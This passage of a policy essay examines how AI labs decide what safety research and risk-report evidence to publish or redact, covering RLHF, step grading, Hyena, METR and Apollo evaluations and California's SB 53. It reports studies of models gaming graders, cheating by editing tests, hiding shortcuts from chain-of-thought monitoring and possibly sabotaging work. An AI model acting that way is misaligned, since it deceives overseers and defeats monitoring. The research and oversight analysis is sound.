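When a lab publishes only part of a result, its choice of units affects what rivals can learn. If Anthropic ran Goodfire's test on Claude, it could report the percentage of neurons the model needs without revealing how many it has. If it also published the number needed, readers could calculate the total. For example, if 320 neurons were 7.8% of the total, the total would be about 4,100. The percentage alone would help outsiders judge whether their findings on open models extend to Claude.

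Reviewers should be especially careful with details about data. Patel and Han (*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, 2026) trained small models with combinations of public recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model recipes by a factor of 3.7. The largest run used only 10¹⁹ calculations, so the ratio may differ at the frontier. But if it is roughly right, a lab that removes its architecture from a safety paper and fully describes how it filtered its data has probably withheld the less valuable information.

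A lab that hesitates to be the only one publishing a figure can offer to publish if others do. The competitive disadvantage is smaller when every lab reveals its position, and outsiders learn more from several curves than from one. OpenAI published without waiting for such an agreement, Anthropic followed less than two weeks later, and commentators have called on Google to do the same.

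## When a safety result depends on a capability method

Anthropic could publish its neuron papers easily because they gave away almost nothing about how it trains Claude. Other safety research is harder to separate from the methods a lab wants to keep. *Entanglement* is the condition in which nobody can explain, check or use a safety result without revealing a capability method. The word also covers looser ties between the two kinds of research. It takes three forms:

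- The safety method is itself a capability method, so anyone who learns how to make a model better behaved also learns how to make it more useful.
- A safety finding inspires capability work. The paper contains no recipe, but it gives someone an idea for one.
- Readers can't judge a safety finding without training details that the lab withholds.

### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known safety method that also improved capability. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used it to train systems for goals that nobody could write down as a formula. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing a person about 900 pairs of short clips and asking which clip in each pair looked more like a backflip.

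For a language model, the usual procedure has four steps:

1. People write good answers to a sample of prompts, and the developer fine-tunes the base model on them.
2. The model writes several answers to each new prompt, and people rank them.
3. The developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. It gives each answer a score *r*, and the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))). If A scores 2 points more than B, the chance is 88%.
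4. The language model practises on more prompts, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The developer usually adds a penalty for drifting too far from the model produced in step 1, because otherwise the model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

OpenAI applied this to GPT-3 and published the results in 2022 under the name InstructGPT. People preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion weights to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks where answers were supposed to use only the information provided, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Even for the largest version, the extra training took about 2% as much computation as pretraining GPT-3. A follower that already had a base model could therefore get a much better product for little money. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in nearly the same way later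 that year.

The InstructGPT paper could not have described its safety method without revealing its capability method, because the procedure that trained the model to make fewer things up also trained it to follow instructions, which customers wanted.

People still disagree about how much RLHF research sped up AI. In 2023 Christiano argued that fine-tuning on good examples worked nearly as well as RLHF for commercial purposes, and that other developers would increasingly have turned to human feedback anyway. In OpenAI's own comparisons, full RLHF did better than fine-tuning alone, and ChatGPT's success drew enormous investment into the field. But a lab could have launched a popular chatbot with a slightly worse method, so publishing RLHF probably sped up AI less than the method's importance suggests.

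### Grading each step of the reasoning

A reward model that scores only the final answer can reward bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people label each step of a model's solutions to mathematics problems as correct, incorrect or neutral, producing about 800,000 labels. They trained a reward model to predict these labels, then scored each solution by multiplying the predicted probabilities that each step was correct. A solution with ten steps, each 98% likely to be correct, scores 0.82, but if one of those probabilities falls to 30%, the score drops to 0.25.

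The team had a model write up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems and used reward models to pick the best one. The reward model trained on individual steps picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for one trained only on final answers and 69.6% for choosing the most common answer.

Lightman and colleagues presented this partly as safety research, because it rewards a model for reasoning in ways that people approve of. They also said it had a "negative alignment tax". An alignment tax is the performance a developer gives up to make a model safer, and here the safer method performed better. They hoped this result would encourage other developers to use the method, and OpenAI released the labels. A reviewer worried about helping rivals catch up could have cited the same result as a reason to withhold the paper.

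The clearest link between this paper and later reasoning models is the people who worked on both. Lightman and three of his co-authors, Karl Cobbe, Vineet Kosaraju and Ilya Sutskever, are listed among the foundational contributors to o1, the reasoning model OpenAI announced in September 2024. But OpenAI said only that reinforcement learning had taught o1 to use its written reasoning productively. It didn't disclose whether any person or model had graded the steps, so outsiders can't tell how much of the published method o1 used.

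DeepSeek left a better record of what it tried. In its 2024 work on a mathematics model, training with scores for each step did slightly better than with scores for final answers. A year later, its report on the reasoning model R1 listed step-by-step grading among its unsuccessful attempts. DeepSeek had found it hard to define a step, to check automatically whether one was correct, and to stop the model from exploiting the reward model. R1 learned its reasoning mainly from rewards for correct final answers. So at least one important follower read the research, tried the method and caught up largely without it. The 2023 paper may have saved followers some time by showing that better rewards could improve reasoning, but they may also have lost some time trying its method.

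Google reveals even less about how it trained Gemini 2.5 Deep Think to reason. The model card lists human preference data among the training materials, so a reasoning model released in 2025 still used a form of human feedback. That description doesn't show whether the feedback covered individual reasoning steps.

### What Hyena borrowed from interpretability

Interpretability research helped inspire Hyena, an architecture meant to replace attention, the part of a transformer that compares every token with every other. The computation that attention requires grows with the square of the text's length, so a text twice as long takes four times as much computation.

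*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) took from interpretability both a reason to think the project could succeed and a set of simple tests. Studies of what happens inside transformers had suggested that language processing uses only a small part of what attention can do. In a *recall* test, the model receives a list of paired symbols, then one of those symbols again, and has to produce its partner. In an *induction* test, it has to continue a sequence that has started to repeat. Anthropic had identified parts of transformers that do this, called induction heads, in 2021 and studied them further in 2022.

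The Stanford-led team added harder versions, for example with a larger vocabulary, and used them to compare possible replacements for attention. They concluded that a good replacement needs to process a text in a way that depends on the text itself, keep its number of weights from growing with the text's length, and be able to connect any two tokens, however far apart.

Hyena gets these properties by alternating two cheap operations. A *long convolution* mixes each position with earlier ones, using a learned filter as long as the text. *Gating* then multiplies the result by numbers computed from the text. If *z* is the signal, *h* the filter, *x* the gate and *t* the position in the text, round *n* is

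*z*ⁿ⁺¹(*t*) = *x*ⁿ(*t*) × (*h*ⁿ ∗ *z*ⁿ)(*t*),

where ∗ stands for convolution. For *N* rounds and a text of *L* tokens, the cost grows with *NL* log₂ *L* instead of *L*². The measured gain over highly optimised attention was twofold at about 8,000 tokens and a hundredfold at about 64,000.

On shorter texts, Hyena matched a transformer with 335 million weights while using 20% less computation in training. By the earlier formula for converting savings into time, that would save about 1.2 months for a follower whose effective compute grows ninefold a year. But this assumes the saving would hold in far larger models, and all the language models the team tested had fewer than a billion weights.

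In a post introducing Hyena, the Stanford group wrote that the work wouldn't have been possible without progress in interpretability, but that may be an overstatement. The recall tests probably saved a lot of time, because a team can train a tiny model on them and reject a bad design without training a language model. But researchers had used such tests on neural networks since at least 2014, and Hyena's gating and long convolutions extended earlier architectures. Without Anthropic's research, someone would probably have built something similar somewhat later.

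Hyena hasn't displaced the transformer. StripedHyena, a 7-billion-parameter language model released in December 2023, uses attention again in some of its layers, and the later Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 use it throughout. A closed lab could be using some of Hyena's ideas, but there is no public sign of it.

The architecture had more success in biology, where sequences are extremely long. Versions of it underlie Evo and Evo 2, models that analyze and generate DNA sequences. Evo's developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data, to make it less useful for designing dangerous viruses. In 2022, a reviewer at an AI lab might have considered whether a paper on induction heads would help rivals improve their chatbots, but would probably not have thought of genome design.

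### Should interpretability stay private?

Those who want more secrecy point out that H3, an earlier architecture on which Hyena builds, also drew on the research into induction heads. They add that interpretability has improved alignment methods about as rarely as it has improved capabilities, so its safety benefits are uncertain too. They also argue that even if nearly every paper is harmless, a single lasting improvement to the transformer could speed up every lab.

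One argument for publishing is that no architecture whose designers credit interpretability is known to have produced a leading language model, and many clever designs stop helping once models get much bigger. The benefits of interpretability research also depend on other people seeing it. Amodei argues that because nobody can see clearly inside models, it is hard to find definitive evidence of dangers such as deception, and so hard to rally support for addressing them. If a lab found such evidence with a private method, outsiders would have to trust the lab's account.

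The disagreement is largely about rare events. Suppose one interpretability paper in 200 contains an idea that saves trailing labs three months, and the rest save them nothing. The average uplift is then less than half a day per paper, which even a modest safety benefit would outweigh. If that idea saves them two years, the average rises to nearly four days, and a lab might reasonably hesitate to publish papers of little safety value. A few years without a major spillover can't rule out such a rare, large gain.

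Secrecy also wouldn't stop the lab itself from using an interpretability result to design a better architecture, and outsiders would lose the safety research.

On balance, labs should publish interpretability research by default and let reviewers stop the occasional paper that points directly to a better design. Outsiders have already used Anthropic's methods, found problems with them and proposed alternatives, while the main documented spillover was modest. Reviewers will miss some of those papers, though. The tests that helped Hyena's designers were also the evidence for what induction heads do, so removing them would have made Anthropic's finding much harder to believe.

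### What readers can conclude about o3

A safety paper can also depend on capability methods that it doesn't describe. Højmark and colleagues, for example, explain in great detail how they measured reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3 model, but say little about the training run they studied.

The researchers mostly tested harmless choices of programming style. In one set of the made-up documents, for example, the grader preferred single quotation marks and the company's leaders preferred double ones, and the other set reversed these preferences. They needed this conflict because, in early trials, models that read about one party's preference tended to assume that the others shared it.

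If *p*₁ is how often a model chooses a style when the grader prefers it, and *p*₂ is how often it does so when the other party prefers it, the gap in favour of the grader is

ln(*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)) − ln(*p*₂/(1 − *p*₂)).

A gap of zero means that swapping the preferences makes no difference. The same formula, applied to their results on broken promises, gives a gap of 0.7 for the early snapshot (rates of 40% and 24%) and 4.2 for the late snapshot (87% and 9%).

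The team made 36 fine-tuned copies of each of four snapshots and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap grew during training when the grader was one of the two parties, and changed much less when it wasn't. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets and mixed on the other two. The team also checked whether later snapshots reasoned for longer or remembered the documents better, and concluded that neither could explain the whole increase.

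The paper identifies the o3 snapshots only by their order, from early to late. It doesn't say what tasks o3 practised on, how the graders scored them, or how much training took place between snapshots, so readers can't tell why the gap grew. Reinforcement learning may teach any sufficiently capable model to track its grader. Or some of o3's graders may have rewarded cheating, in which case another lab could avoid much of the problem by fixing its own graders.

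Experiments on open-weight models make the second explanation plausible. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two such models on programming tasks they could pass by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues measured how far each model's style shifted towards the grader's preference. For gpt-oss-120b, the average shift rose from 33 percentage points in the original model to 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. Outsiders can study this effect without o3, but these experiments don't show that o3's graders had the same fault.

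An informal update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team seems to conflict with this finding. The researchers report that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning rather than later stages such as reinforcement learning. They had expected otherwise, and they warn against applying the result to other companies' models. The two findings may be compatible, since they concern different behaviours. The companies may also train their models differently, but outsiders can't check this because the Gemini team used Google's private fine-tuning data and the o3 team used OpenAI's private snapshots.

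Even so, readers of the o3 paper can conclude that one commercial training run made a model more sensitive to what it thought its grader wanted, at least on these tests. The result may not hold for the o3 that OpenAI released, because the snapshots had no safety training. Other labs can run the measurement on their own snapshots, but a small gap could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the test didn't work. The team had to adjust its documents and training extensively before the measurement became reliable.

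### Google's penalty on written reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) reports that Google, while training a model, accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The penalty was meant to discourage cheating, but it also created an incentive for the model to stop mentioning cheating.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the main figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. Words related to cheating became 61% less common in its reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions became 26% more common. In a similar run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start. This comparison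 makes it much more likely that the penalty caused the change.

The figures are hard to combine. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in some period early in training, 11 of them silently. If the 26% rise means that it later took 126, then 46 were silent and it mentioned 80. Silent shortcuts would have quadrupled, but mentioned ones would have fallen by only about a tenth, far less than the 61% fall in the words. Perhaps the model mentioned its shortcuts more briefly, or perhaps Google's measures cover different things. Google could clear this up by explaining how it counted shortcuts and mentions, without revealing anything to rivals about how to build Gemini.

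The passage Cheng quotes describes the run as small and unconnected to any production model. It doesn't give the strength of the penalty, the tasks or the size of the model. Other developers can reasonably take it as a warning against penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, but they can't tell from it how weak a penalty would be safe, or whether any released Gemini model hides its shortcuts.

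Researchers can answer some of these questions with open models. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note, used the small model Qwen3-4B to test whether penalties on a model's answers can also affect its reasoning.

Outsiders can also test released models, though sometimes too late to help. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which could make the reasoning less useful for catching misbehaviour. Nobody noticed this when the model came out because the test for it didn't exist yet. The test measures the ability but can't show which part of Google's training produced it.

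### Taking the method out

A reviewer can test whether a safety result depends on a capability method by removing the method from the draft and seeing whether someone who doesn't know it can still understand, check and apply the result.

| Result, without the capability method | Understand | Check | Apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback makes a model better behaved | Only that behaviour improved | Only by testing the finished model | No |
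| Grading steps picks out better solutions | Only that some better reward model exists | No | No |
| Induction heads continue repeated patterns | Yes | Yes, on open models | Yes |
| o3 became more reward-seeking during training | Yes, but not why | The measurement, but not the o3 result | To detect the problem, but not to prevent it |
| A penalty made a model hide its shortcuts | Mostly | The general effect, on open models | As a warning, but not to set a safe limit |

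The research on induction heads passes this test easily because it had no capability method to remove, yet it helped to inspire the Hyena architecture. The test can't detect findings that might give someone else an idea, so the reviewer also has to ask a capability researcher what they would try after reading the paper. For the induction heads research, someone who works on architectures would have been a better choice than someone who works on safety.

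### Remedies and what they cost

If readers can't check a result, the lab can try to reproduce it on an open model. This can take fairly little compute. In the reward-seeking study, each fine-tuned copy of gpt-oss-120b trained on about 20 million tokens, so a full set of 36 needed roughly 740 million, compared with the trillions used in pretraining. Reproducing a trend across a long run of reinforcement learning would take much more compute. The size of the effect may also differ between models. Cheating raised the average shift by 53 percentage points in one open model and by 13 in the other, so neither figure is a good estimate for a closed model. And if the effect appears only when the lab uses its private training method, publishing the open version would reveal that method on a smaller scale.

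If readers can't understand why a result occurred without knowing about the method, the lab can report the method's effects without giving its exact settings. OpenAI could say whether any of o3's graders rewarded cheating, and plot the gap against the fraction of the training run completed. Google could plot silent shortcuts against the strength of the penalty, with the strongest penalty it tried scaled to 1. Other labs would see the shape of the relationship, but they would still have to find safe settings themselves and trust that the lab hadn't left out inconvenient results.

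Such reports would be easier to compare if labs described training in the same way. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures during reinforcement learning make a trait more common. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research helped develop the framework. If it works on the largest training runs, a lab could report that a certain kind of pressure had increased reward-seeking without publishing the tasks that created that pressure.

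Labs that agree to report effects may still report too little. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over whether OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text than earlier models. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report on this. Publishing a fixed set of measurements with every model would leave less room for such disputes and reveal little about training.

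If only a few labs could apply a safety result, the leading lab can privately share the details it withheld with those labs' safety teams. But other researchers then can't check the finding, and the labs that most need the details may be the rivals the leading lab is trying to slow down.

Sometimes the capability method is itself the safety measure, so the lab must either publish it in full or leave others without it. Suppose the long-project lab discovers that grading each day's work as well as the finished project stops its model from hiding failed tests, and also lets the model reach the same skill with 20% less computation. By the earlier formula, a follower would gain at most about 1.2 months. If three other labs would each need a year on average to find the method themselves, publishing could spare them up to a combined 36 months of training models that hide their failures, so the lab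 should probably publish. If the method halved the computation, the follower could gain 3.8 months, and the decision would depend much more on how dangerous that follower was.

The saving that makes the method risky to publish is also the feature most likely to persuade a careless developer to use it, and the lab should count this as a benefit of publishing. Such a developer might ignore a safety measure that makes its models worse or more expensive, but it has a strong reason to adopt one that makes them cheaper.

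## Letting outsiders check what the public version omits

Labs often base their claims that a model is safe partly on how they trained it. As with the findings on o3 and on Google's penalty, outsiders may be unable to judge such claims without training details that rivals also want. A person who has dealt with the labs told Reuters that the property they guard most closely can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

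The evidence needed to check a lab's claim is most likely to help rivals when the claim is about how fast the lab is progressing. If a lab says that AI isn't yet greatly accelerating its research, the evidence may include its computing budget, its training efficiency and the scores of its unreleased models. From these together, a rival could learn a great deal about the lab's lead. The lab can show this evidence to a few outsiders in confidence and let them publish a judgement. Everyone else then has to judge how far to trust those outsiders and how much the lab allowed them to see and report.

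### The case for publishing the evidence

Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that a trusted outsider's verdict isn't enough. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and that companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to prove or disprove. She therefore wants evaluators to work less like auditors checking off claims and more like scientists, investigating questions and publishing as much of their evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but they could form their own view of the difficult judgements.

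She expects this to help other labs, which need to know a safety practice in detail to copy it. Scientists outside the industry, who gain much less than lab employees from moving fast, could also join the debate about safety standards. Finally, other people could check the evaluators' work. If a company hired a friendly firm that investigated poorly, readers could see this from a published account of the evidence, but not from a one-line verdict.

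Anthropic gives the main reasons for not publishing everything in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Some information about its safety work is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information", and some could help malicious actors. A detailed account of how a company catches people who misuse its model, for instance, would show them what to avoid.

The first benefit Cotra lists is that researchers at AI companies, by her account, study one another's papers, system cards and risk reports to learn how others handle practical problems such as monitoring. But they or their colleagues can also search the same documents for hints about capability, which could help rivals catch up. If a longer lead gives more time for safety work, publishing all the evidence about a risk could make that risk slightly worse.

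This is a good argument for removing particular details, but a much weaker one for removing most of the evidence. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, it explained its methods but kept its prompts and code private. She thinks a careful reader could still interpret the findings about as well as she could. Who decides which details to remove is a harder question, because the company that wants to protect a secret may also want to protect its reputation.

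### Anthropic's rules for redaction

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out how the company makes these decisions. Under version 3.4, in force since 8 July, Anthropic publishes a *risk report* every three to six months. Each report assesses how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe, and whether its safeguards are good enough. The company may cut material from the public version on four grounds:

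- *Legal compliance*, for example with export controls, national security restrictions or contracts.
- *Intellectual property*, including technical details of models and training, trade secrets and other confidential business information.
- *Public safety*, if someone could use the information to cause harm.
- *Privacy* of individuals.

Anthropic can also redact on grounds other than these, and the intellectual property ground already covers nearly everything a lab trying to catch up would want. It promises to keep redactions to a minimum, disclose that each one exists and try to give a brief reason, though it warns that many reasons will be "very high-level". Version 3.4 introduced the duty to disclose each redaction, although Anthropic says its previous report already met it.

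The same version promises the full text to at least 200 people and gives other employees a version with minimal cuts. Anthropic used to promise the full text to all staff with regular clearance. The change lowers the risk of a leak but leaves fewer people who could notice if the public version is misleading.

#### When an outside review is compulsory

Anthropic has to commission an outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if it crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research. That could happen if models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It could also happen if AI progress has doubled in speed, AI itself plausibly accounts for much of the change, and the trend seems likely to bring further acceleration.

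Anthropic considers a report significantly redacted if it leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important, so that someone with only the public version "could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with our conclusions". The chief executive, the executive responsible for the policy, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report meets this definition. The trust, whose members own no shares in Anthropic, chooses some of the company's directors. It can also request a review of any report, and it must approve the reviewers.

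Without such a request, Anthropic could publish a heavily redacted report on a model below the threshold with no outside review. The public would then be relying on the company's judgement of both the level of risk and whether the model is below the threshold.

When a review is compulsory, the reviewer receives the report within a week of the board, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The reviewer's copy may omit only what the company must withhold by law or to preserve its legal rights. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. Besides assessing the argument, they have to report on:

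- the general nature and extent of the redactions;
- whether they agree with the reasons Anthropic gives for them;
- whether the cuts strike a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's;
- whether any cut matters to a disagreement between them and Anthropic.

Reviewers are not allowed to disclose confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. Otherwise they can publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. The item on disagreements is probably the most useful to readers, because they can learn from it whether the reviewer and the company disagree about evidence the public can see.

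### Reading a redacted risk report

The table of contents in Anthropic's roughly 100-page *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists one appendix only as "[Appendix redacted]", without its title. The entry falls between an appendix on the company's levels of protection and one on keeping model weights secure, so the redacted appendix may also concern security.

The number of such gaps is a poor measure of how much Anthropic withheld. In the section on automated research, METR found no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted it to comment on. But the argument there relied heavily on private tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of staff, which the company only summarised. Evidence that was never in a report doesn't have to be marked as a redaction. METR didn't examine whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

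Anthropic had concluded that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) replied in May that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. It thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how Anthropic had framed its questions. It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. Most of this criticism concerned Anthropic's reasoning, so readers could follow it without seeing the private evidence.

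METR was more positive about a separate Anthropic report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. After reading an unredacted copy, METR judged in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved some parts. An evaluator can also improve a report before the public sees it. METR (2025) followed up on Anthropic's arguments and obtained further private evidence during a pilot review of an earlier sabotage report, and both organisations revised their documents several times.

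#### Cuts that mattered little, and cuts that mattered more

Companies' redactions of METR's reports used to be fairly minor. Lucas Sato of METR said that its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 left out details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. None of this affected the conclusions. In a later review of OpenAI's testing of its gpt-oss models, METR (2025) made one material edit at the company's request. METR had explained how OpenAI responded to one of its recommendations by comparing a published paper with an earlier draft, which OpenAI considered confidential. The conclusions stayed the same, but readers lost some evidence about how the company responds to criticism.

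In early 2026 METR examined the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what is disclosed in the text.

METR's November report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic left out most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because the company removed it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

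METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions and to disclose whether they depended on redacted material. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. It said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. That makes the omission more serious, because other researchers might have interpreted the evidence differently.

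The public evidence is not enough to tell whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold. Since October 2025, scores on the company's capability index have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but was very unsure.

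The threshold compares the current pace of progress with the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. If progress is now twice as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one. AI has then raised the pace by a factor of 2/1.2, or 1.7, which is below the threshold. If progress is three times as fast and AI's share of the increase is the same, the factor is 3/1.4, or 2.1, which is above it. METR considered both cases possible, so whether the threshold has been met depends on evidence that only Anthropic and METR have seen.

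#### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The public version of Anthropic's August risk report left out a few sentences that matter for judging how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly described the research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

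The public wording matched Anthropic's best estimate, so it wasn't false, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. Concern about rivals can't explain the choice of words, because a rival who read "roughly two" would learn nothing about how to build a model. The difference matters to everyone else because a doubling is part of the threshold, and the threshold helps determine whether an outside review is compulsory.

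In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could reach this view because it had read the private report as part of its larger investigation. Someone with only the public version would have had little reason to suspect that Anthropic was so close to the threshold.

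### Who controls an evaluator's report

In September 2026 Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. Until at least 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were privately asking for strict control over publication, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. The labs worried that evaluators working in their offices might take secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and forbidding anyone placed at one lab from working at another at the same time.

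A ban like that would protect secrets but could make it harder for one team to compare several labs, as METR did in early 2026. An evaluator who has seen only one company's safeguards can't easily tell whether they are unusually weak.

*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it reviews and approves reports from new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it doesn't want to approve whole reports, but that it usually removes confidential details and evaluators can disclose that it made large cuts. One of the unnamed sources said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. The companies' statements confirm that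 they wanted some control, but not that they wanted as much as the sources claimed.

#### Anthropic and METR

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The six evaluators can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Anthropic can't veto the publication of their risk analysis. But it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

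The November report was an early test of such terms. Anthropic had no veto, so it couldn't stop METR from publishing an inconvenient conclusion or from telling readers that most of the best evidence was missing. But it could still redact enough to keep readers from checking that conclusion properly. A lab can therefore give up its veto and keep most of the control that matters to other scientists.

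#### OpenAI and its four assessors

A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI systems' behaviour. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Each group has a particular subject; Transluce's staff will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

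Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the methods used to align and control them. The team plans to examine training, tests and internal use, and whether anyone could detect the relevant reasoning. OpenAI also agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency".

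These terms are narrower than Anthropic's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts them with the "employee level" access that Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but he concludes that the company hasn't kept Altman's promise. He hopes the pilot will lead to something closer to it.

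The limits soon caused a dispute. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Apollo might be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would catch them if they did. Outsiders can't yet tell which side is right about what the two agreed.

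Restricting an assessor's access can do more damage than redacting a report. If METR reads a document and Anthropic then removes it from the published text, METR can at least warn readers that something important is missing, whereas Apollo can't describe evidence it never sees. Apollo's right to discuss the limits on its work is a partial remedy. It takes away very little of OpenAI's lead, because a rival learns nothing about training from hearing that an assessor couldn't examine it.

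The right to ask for delays also needs limits. A lab may need time to fix a security flaw, but it has no similar reason to delay a judgement that its safety tests are poor.

### What California lets developers cut

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has regulated some of these documents since January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework on how they manage catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new frontier model. They may redact information when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. In the published version, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow. They must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

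These grounds are narrower than Anthropic's. A company has to show that a cut is necessary, and "trade secrets" covers less than "other confidential business information". Keeping the redacted text also makes it riskier for a company to misuse redactions. If a model causes an accident three years after its release, investigators could find out whether the developer had cut a warning from its report.

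However, the act doesn't require companies to show the full text to an independent reviewer before publication, so it's possible that nobody will examine the cuts until something has gone wrong. Developers must send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and the public doesn't see those summaries. Anthropic uses separate documents to address legal requirements that differ from its own policy, so the five-year rule may not cover everything it removes from a risk report. The act also applies only to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train.

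### Sharing evidence between labs

A lab that won't publish a safety finding can still share it with other labs. The main organisation for this is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In 2025 its members agreed to exchange information about flaws in their safeguards, threats to their systems and worrying capabilities.

Labs can share some findings privately with rivals more easily than others. If a lab discovers a prompt that defeats several companies' safeguards, it has a good reason not to publish the prompt, but it can warn those companies without explaining how it trains its own models. If it instead discovers why its new training method makes models hide failed tests, sharing the finding would mean telling rivals about the method. The lab may be more willing to tell an evaluator, who has no competing model to improve.

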